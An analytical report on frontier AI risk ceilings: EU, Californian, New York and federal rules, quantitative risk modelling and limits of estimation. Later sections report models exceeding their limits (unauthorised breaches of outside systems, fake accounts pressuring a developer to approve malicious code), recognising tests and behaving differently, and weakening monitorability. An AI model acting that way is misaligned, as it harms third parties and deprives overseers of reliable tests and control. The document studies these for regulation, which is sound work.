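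The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. It can also restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent would be €600 million.

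The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. In September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

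OpenAI and Anthropic were the first test cases. During the summer, OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents about these incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists its questions, which include how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security.

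By early December the Commission had still only asked questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The questions officials have described cover security, outside testing, monitoring and incidents, but not whether the level of risk a company accepts is too high.

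The AI Act's exemption for research may also limit the investigations, because the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. Companies that signed the code promised to assess risks during development as well, but if the legal experts are right, the EU may be unable to enforce part of that promise.

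The AI Office is also small. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold. A year later, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

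### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers choose their own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they must publish a framework that describes them. The framework must also describe how the developer applies safeguards and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company.

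SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

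These figures define how severe an event must be for the law to apply, but they don't limit how likely it may be. On an F/N diagram, they would mark a number of deaths but no maximum frequency. If one model had a 1 in 10 yearly chance of contributing to such an event and another had a 1 in 1,000 chance, SB 53 would require both developers to publish and follow a framework, but it would not forbid either release.

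California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking the developer's own framework, so the state could enforce a risk ceiling if a company put one in its framework. But this gives companies a reason to avoid firm limits, since a prosecutor could prove a breach of "below 1 in 10,000" more easily than a breach of "sufficiently minimized". The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties and far less for the largest.

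SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risks at acceptable levels, and it did not prevent the change.

New York came closer to setting a risk ceiling. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban was a qualitative ceiling, and courts rather than companies would ultimately have decided what "unreasonable" meant.

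Courts often judge reasonableness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A $10 million filter that cut the chance of a $1 billion loss by 2 percentage points would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so leaving it out would probably be unreasonable. A developer that had taken every worthwhile precaution might have been judged reasonable even if the remaining risk was large, unless the court also considered whether the developer should have released the model at all.

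Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the act will not limit the risk they may take.

### Proposals in Congress and the White House

Some federal proposals from late 2026 would give government officials the power to approve or stop a model. The law would not have to set a ceiling on risk or list required safeguards.

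Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what they would add:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. It is the clearest case of an approval power.
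- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, centered on risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would be a ceiling on the pace of progress instead of on risk.

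The "Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI", a proposal from November 2026, sorts models by hazard level and, like most company policies, requires specific safeguards when a model reaches a given level. It would also work as a ceiling if no safeguards were enough at its highest level.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that includes a trigger for blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

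How strict any such trigger is depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a law lets the government block a model whose yearly risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 10,000, and experts put the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the government must prove that the model is over the limit, it will probably fail, and the developer can release the model. If the developer must instead prove that the model is under the limit, it will probably fail too, and the model stays off the market.

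The White House has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Neither this requirement nor the White House's Joint Commitment is a statute.

In September, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026). The letter calls for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but even it does not ask Congress to set a maximum level of risk.

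| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Type | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | In use; voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Ceiling without a set level, plus safeguards | The company, which must justify its choice to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | In force | Duty to publish and follow a framework | The company |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Duty to publish and follow a framework | The company |
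| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval power | The regulator |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Evaluations and power to block | The regulator, if it blocks a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Power to block, plus possible limits on capability growth | The regulator |
| Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI | Proposal | Safeguards matched to hazard levels | Whoever sets the levels |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked draft | Power to block once a trigger is met | Congress, through the trigger |
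| White House Joint Commitment | Not a statute | Commitment | No level set in law |

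## How is risk from an AI model turned into a number?

The EU code requires companies to estimate risk with "state of the art" methods but does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus among experts on what these methods are. Some of the most detailed published attempts to estimate AI risk come from SaferAI, a research organization that adapts methods from nuclear power and other hazardous industries.

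### From a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's procedure in six steps:

1. Choose harm scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Then split the chance of success into the stages of the attack.
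3. Estimate these inputs for a world without AI.
4. Pick test results that bear on each input, such as a model's score on hacking tasks.
5. Ask experts how each input would change if attackers had a model that could pass those tests.
6. Combine the inputs, and the uncertainty about them, into a range for the yearly harm.

In the second step, narrow stages are easier to match to a test, but they can leave out routes that an attacker might take. An expert who estimates the overall chance that state hackers get into a power company can draw on everything they know about break-ins. If the expert instead estimates the chance of success for three named routes, the result leaves out any other route.

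The evidence for the inputs is weak. Jackson and colleagues note that test results show whether a model has an ability, not how often people would use it to do harm. Incident reports rarely record whether AI contributed to an attack. Expert judgment can fill these gaps, but it is slow to collect and prone to bias, and experts struggle to give informed answers without some data to start from.

### A ransomware gang with and without AI

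*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of them, organized gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with roughly 700 criminal groups that use rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs and that 40 percent of those attacked companies of this size, which left 80. About 40 percent of the 80 would both steal and encrypt data, and 29 percent of those would break in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs.

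A gang's workload suggested about 150 attempts a year, while records of past attacks suggested 350, and the researchers settled on 200. An attack has nine uncertain stages, such as spreading from the first computer to others (65 percent likely to succeed) and encrypting the files (80 percent). Multiplying all nine gives a 6.4 percent chance of success. Recovery costs the victim about $650,000. Around 30 percent of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the average damage is about $0.8 million. The expected damage without AI is therefore

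10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

As a check, the researchers used these gangs' ransom income to estimate the total for all ransomware criminals. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024.

The table repeats the calculation for gangs that use AI.

| Input | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that can solve the hardest test tasks |
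|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected damage per year | $102 million | $258 million | About $600 million |

The bottom row is the product of the inputs, which are the most likely values from Murray and colleagues' model. Of these inputs, the AI of October 2025 changes the chance of success the most, raising it by about 70 percent. The October 2025 column is already dated, since OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking less than a year later.

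On these figures, the AI of October 2025 adds $156 million a year in damage, but only if every gang can use it without restrictions. Murray and colleagues suggest accounting for safeguards with one more factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If safeguards denied that access to 80 percent of gangs, the added damage would fall to about $31 million a year.

A regulator could also work backward from a ceiling and a capability to the required strength of a safeguard, using the link Campos and colleagues draw among the three. If the ceiling on added damage from this scenario were $20 million a year, safeguards would have to keep out about 87 percent of the gangs.

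### How experts link test scores to risk

The values in the AI columns depend on a judgment about what test scores mean in the real world. SaferAI first tried the approach in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked a single hacking benchmark to a single input. For the ransomware scenario, the researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws).

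The researchers asked experts how likely a gang would be to get into the company's network using an AI model that could solve a given task but nothing harder. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round, for ten inputs at five levels of difficulty.

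Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower. The AI columns in the table use the simulated experts' estimates. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large, so if they are right, $258 million is far too low.

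The AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. It reduced the expected damage in the other two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages, so part of the reduction may come from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI helps most.

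### Carrying the uncertainty through

A single figure such as $258 million doesn't show how unsure the experts were. The last step of the procedure is therefore a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this 100,000 times to show how widely the total could vary. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, 90 percent of the results fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year.

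The simulation also shows why multiplying the most likely values can mislead. That method gives an 11 percent chance that an attack succeeds, but the most common result in the simulation was under 2 percent. The chance of getting into the network, for example, is most likely 66 percent but could plausibly be as low as 18 percent. With nine stages, at least one probability is often far below its most likely value, and a single low probability lowers the whole product.

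Links between inputs can push the total the other way. Suppose nobody knows whether a new model is good at hacking. If it is, each of two stages of an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time, and if it isn't, each succeeds 10 percent of the time. If both possibilities are equally likely, the chance of completing both stages is 41 percent, the average of 81 percent and 1 percent. Multiplying the average for each stage, 50 percent, gives only 25 percent.

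Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume inputs are independent, though this is rarely justified. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that could be linked, too many to estimate one by one. SaferAI's simulation reduces the problem by taking all the values in a round from the same expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one input is usually pessimistic about the others.

Someone must then decide which part of the range to compare with a ceiling. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a cautious assessor could use the upper end, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary rules could use the lower end. Under a ceiling of $1 billion a year, the ransomware scenario would pass at the lower end and fail at the upper end.

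### Bands and networks

Assessors who distrust precise figures can use wide bands. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear engineers use to combine the chances of smaller failures, to AI. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the method estimates likelihood as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

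Multiplying invented values of 50, 2 and 10 percent gives 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000. The assessor puts this probability in a band that covers a wide range of odds, then combines it with a severity band to get one of ten risk levels. Two assessors whose estimates differ by a factor of three may still reach the same level. But if a ceiling lies inside a band, the level alone can't show whether a model is over it.

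Assessors using this method work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect, so that they don't consider only familiar scenarios. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could cause them. Murray and colleagues call the result systematic but potentially overwhelming.

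Jackson and several colleagues have also proposed using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Their network estimates the chance that AI-enabled cyberattacks cross a limit that would trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment. It includes defenders as well as attackers, whereas SaferAI's cyber models leave out new defenses.

One drawback is that the number of estimates grows quickly with the number of causes. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 8 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. A standard network also can't include loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

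*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about harm directly, without modeling each route to it. For every type of risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The survey covers many more risks than SaferAI's method, but it doesn't break its estimates into steps, so a reader who disagrees with one can't see which step to dispute.

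### Biological attacks

The best-known estimates of risk from biological weapons come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The experts' median estimate was a 0.3 percent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

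The institute then asked how this would change if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The experts' median rose to 1.5 percent. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4 percent. Most of the experts had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in 2025.

Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the safeguards remove about 90 percent of the risk that AI adds. The remaining increase is 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000 per year. Rule A, the example ceiling from the first section, allowed one deployment to add 1 in 10,000, so the remaining increase is ten times that limit.

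The test the institute used measures knowledge, but making a virus also requires successful laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

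This result helps estimate one input, the chance that an unskilled attacker succeeds at the laboratory stages. It does not show how many people would try, how much AI helps trained biologists, or how an attacker would spread the virus. Murray and colleagues cite Halstead and Righetti's estimates of how epidemic risk would change if AI enabled another 10 percent of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The trial is a rough check on whether such an increase is realistic, and its results would be hard to reconcile with one that large.

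But a smaller gain could still matter. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Doubling that rate would double the estimated risk from unskilled attackers if the other inputs stayed the same. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them.

### Why is loss of control harder to model?

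The ransomware calculation starts with known gangs and past attacks, but loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline. The security breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 provide some evidence, though a few breaches during testing are little help in estimating how often a catastrophe would happen.

The "attacker" in this case is the AI system itself, which makes the first inputs hard to define. If one copy of a model has a hidden goal, millions of identical copies may have it too. The number of attackers could therefore be zero or millions, and an average would describe neither case. Jackson and colleagues add that such systems may evade safeguards. They also report concerns that models can recognize tests, which would make good behavior in a test weak evidence about behavior elsewhere.

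Assessors can still measure some of the steps. Suppose a disaster requires a model to have a dangerous hidden goal, act on it, and get past monitoring. Researchers can test the monitoring by telling a model to attempt sabotage. If the monitors catch 95 of 100 attempts, the estimated chance of a miss is 5 percent, at least for attempts like those. But if experts put the chance of a hidden goal anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the final estimate will vary by a factor of 100.

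A safety case can combine such evidence, and some researchers have tried to attach probabilities to its claims. But a case that depends on many claims needs very strong evidence for each one. If it depends on ten independent claims, each must be 99.9 percent certain for the conclusion to be 99 percent certain.

Another option is to leave the worst outcomes out of the calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends guarantees against events that would be unacceptable at any probability, with numerical estimates for other risks. For loss of control, however, developers would first need a safeguard reliable enough to support such a guarantee.

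RAND has also run war games in which participants respond to a loss of control over AI. The games can reveal gaps in planning but don't produce a probability. RAND concluded that governments lack even a common framework for analyzing such events.

### Asking insurers about disasters that haven't happened

Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, which don't exist for an AI catastrophe. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and co-authors Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose a method that the US government already uses for terrorism. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress created a program in which the government shares insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them and the government.

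In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the crash site and how long the cloud service is down. All but the smallest insurers in the program must take part, and at least 90 percent respond. The whole program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. They argue that it would give regulators cost estimates for disasters that have not yet happened, and that writing the scenarios would itself suggest ways to prevent them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) give the theory behind the proposal. They think the main weakness of current analysis is that analysts fail to imagine many possible catastrophes, because people tend to infer future risks only from past experience.

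An AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, whereas the terrorism scenarios are limited to particular places and companies. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this may make the exercise harder but think it is worth trying. Insurers already estimate losses from cyberattacks and other disasters that AI might cause, and many people considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001.

Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to discourage exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. This is less convincing, because the Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. Their answers provide an estimate of damage per success, as in the ransomware calculation, but not the other three inputs. In one terrorism scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants cost more than $240 billion. The expected loss would be $240 million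 a year if the annual chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000, but only $2.4 million if it were 1 in 100,000.

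## Are the estimates good enough to enforce a ceiling?

Whether an AI model passes a risk ceiling can depend on which part of the estimated range the regulator uses. Suppose the ceiling is 2 in 10,000 per year. An assessor's median estimate for a new model is 1 in 10,000, meaning the assessor thinks the true risk is equally likely to be above or below that figure. The assessor also sees a 5 percent chance that the risk is above 1 in 1,000, so that figure is the 95th percentile. The model passes if the regulator uses the median and fails if the regulator uses the 95th percentile.

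Multiplying many uncertain inputs tends to produce a log-normal range, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. If this range is log-normal, the two figures determine its mean:

σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.4

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 2.7 in 10,000

The model passes if the regulator uses the median, and fails if the regulator uses the mean or the 95th percentile.

The mean determines how many deaths to expect. If nine equally credible experts put a risk at 1 in 10,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100, the median is 1 in 10,000 but the mean is about 1 in 900. But the mean depends heavily on the most extreme possibilities, which are the hardest to check. If the assessor's 95th percentile were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the median would stay the same but the mean would rise to about 50 in 10,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission nevertheless chose the mean for its 1986 safety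 goals.

A ceiling on the 95th percentile is stricter, and it gives developers a reason to gather evidence. If better tests lowered the assessor's 95th percentile to 2 in 10,000 but left the median unchanged, the mean would fall to 1.1 in 10,000, and the model would pass on the median, the mean and the 95th percentile.

### The record in nuclear power and spaceflight

The Reactor Safety Study (1975), a US government project led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to its summary, a group of 100 nuclear plants was about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people or more.

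In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method, but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low and thought it had greatly understated its margins of error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and core melts had destroyed five reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At the study's figure of 1 in 20,000 per year, the expected number was 0.7. The three Fukushima reactors failed because of the same tsunami, so it is fairer to count three accidents, but the chance of even three would be only about 4 percent if the figure applied to every reactor. It was not meant to apply that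 widely, because the study covered two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. Compared with the worldwide record, the figure was too low by a factor of about four counting accidents, or seven counting reactors.

The study was better at finding weak points. It attributed more of the risk to small leaks and operator errors than to the large pipe breaks that had most worried regulators. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault, which a stuck valve and confused operators made much worse.

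Estimates for the Space Shuttle varied far more. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

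NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 1 in a million. The shuttle would have met a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 by the managers' estimate but not by the engineers'. An outsider could have guessed which estimate to believe, because about 1 in 25 earlier rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900).

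### Too few incidents to count

AI has no such record, and even smaller incidents are hard to count. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious.

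Three cases in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. In a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 1 in 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anyone estimating the rate in ordinary use would have to decide which of these settings ordinary use resembles.

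Small incidents can still help an assessor estimate single steps toward a disaster, such as how often a model exceeds its instructions. They can also correct an overconfident judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. If a ceiling had been set between those two ratings, incidents that nobody had planned to measure would have made Anthropic's models non-compliant.

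### Attackers who adapt and routes nobody listed

People who want to misuse a model change their methods when a safeguard stops them, so a filter that has worked may stop working. One reply is that testers can adapt too. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

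This measures the strength of a defense, not the probability that someone will break it. A defense that takes several hours to break might stop a bored teenager but hardly delay a group that has planned an attack for a year. One successful attacker can also share the method with others.

Assessors may also overlook a route to harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature and find that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An assessor listing dangers from terrorists and criminals could also easily leave out the danger from a government safety test. During AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

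Assessors can partly allow for what they have missed. If two of the last five incidents followed routes not on their list, they could multiply their estimate by 5/3. But this assumes that they overlook catastrophes about as often as small incidents, and they have no catastrophes to check that against.

### Models that suspect a test

Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognizes the test. In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor new models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

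Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 test runs and suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of them. If it behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, all the misbehavior comes from the other 4 percent of runs, where the rate is 0.001 / 0.04, or 2.5 percent. The rate in real use could then be 25 times the measured one. If the testers saw no misbehavior, they couldn't correct the measured rate this way, because multiplying zero by 25 gives zero.

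The 96 percent figure probably overstates the problem, since a model may consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is or changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits. Reviewers connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made in 43 percent of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

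A model that believes it is in a test might behave worse, so tests could overstate its risk as well as understate it. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude may have attacked real systems partly because it thought they were part of the exercise. Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

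The most promising answer is to give testers deeper access to models, because a model's written output reveals little about whether it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The reviewers behind the 43 percent figure used tools that read a model's internal states. With such tools, testers could compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU code already requires companies to minimize the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming.

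### Sudden jumps in ability

An estimate can also become outdated between one model and the next. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold much longer.

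The result does not measure the risk to real companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their safeguards against hacking turned off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

The jump also looks smaller on tests that give partial credit. The security firm Irregular tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

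Both sets of results make sense if a break-in requires many steps in a row. In a 20-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time completes about 1 percent of its attacks, while one that succeeds 98 percent of the time completes about 67 percent. A regulator who tracked success at each step would therefore get more warning than one who watched only for complete break-ins.

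But forecasts based on steadier measures have also been too low. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. A safety margin based on the slower rate would have been too small within months.

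### Who gains from a low number?

The difficulties above could make an estimate too high or too low, but a developer under a binding limit wants a low one. Koessler and colleagues see a trade-off in binding limits, because a company that can't adjust the limit afterward is more tempted to adjust the estimate.

A company can underestimate risk without lying. If it multiplies ten inputs and sets each at a defensible value 20 percent below its best guess, the result is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of what the best guesses would give. An auditor who checked any one input would find nothing unreasonable. Feynman thought NASA's managers might have given their figure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed it.

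The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues worried about this too. Of 98 statements, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2), and next most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Private-sector respondents agreed much less than others that companies should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

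Four remedies could help:

- **Separate assessors for each step.** One group could estimate the number of attackers, another the chance of getting past the filters, and so on, without knowing the ceiling or one another's answers. Nobody could then adjust an input to bring the total under the limit. However, someone still has to choose the steps, and assessors who work apart may miss links between them.
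- **Estimates by the regulator.** These don't depend on the company's interests, but they require staff, access and secure facilities. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests in August 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that it could resume most of its work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that pause. Regulators may also lean toward high estimates, because the public blames them for disasters more than for delayed products.
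- **Published reasoning.** Outsiders can dispute an input only if they can see it, as cheema did with Anthropic's audits. The evaluation group METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they relied only on the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, but a regulator would need reviewers with more access and no such restriction.
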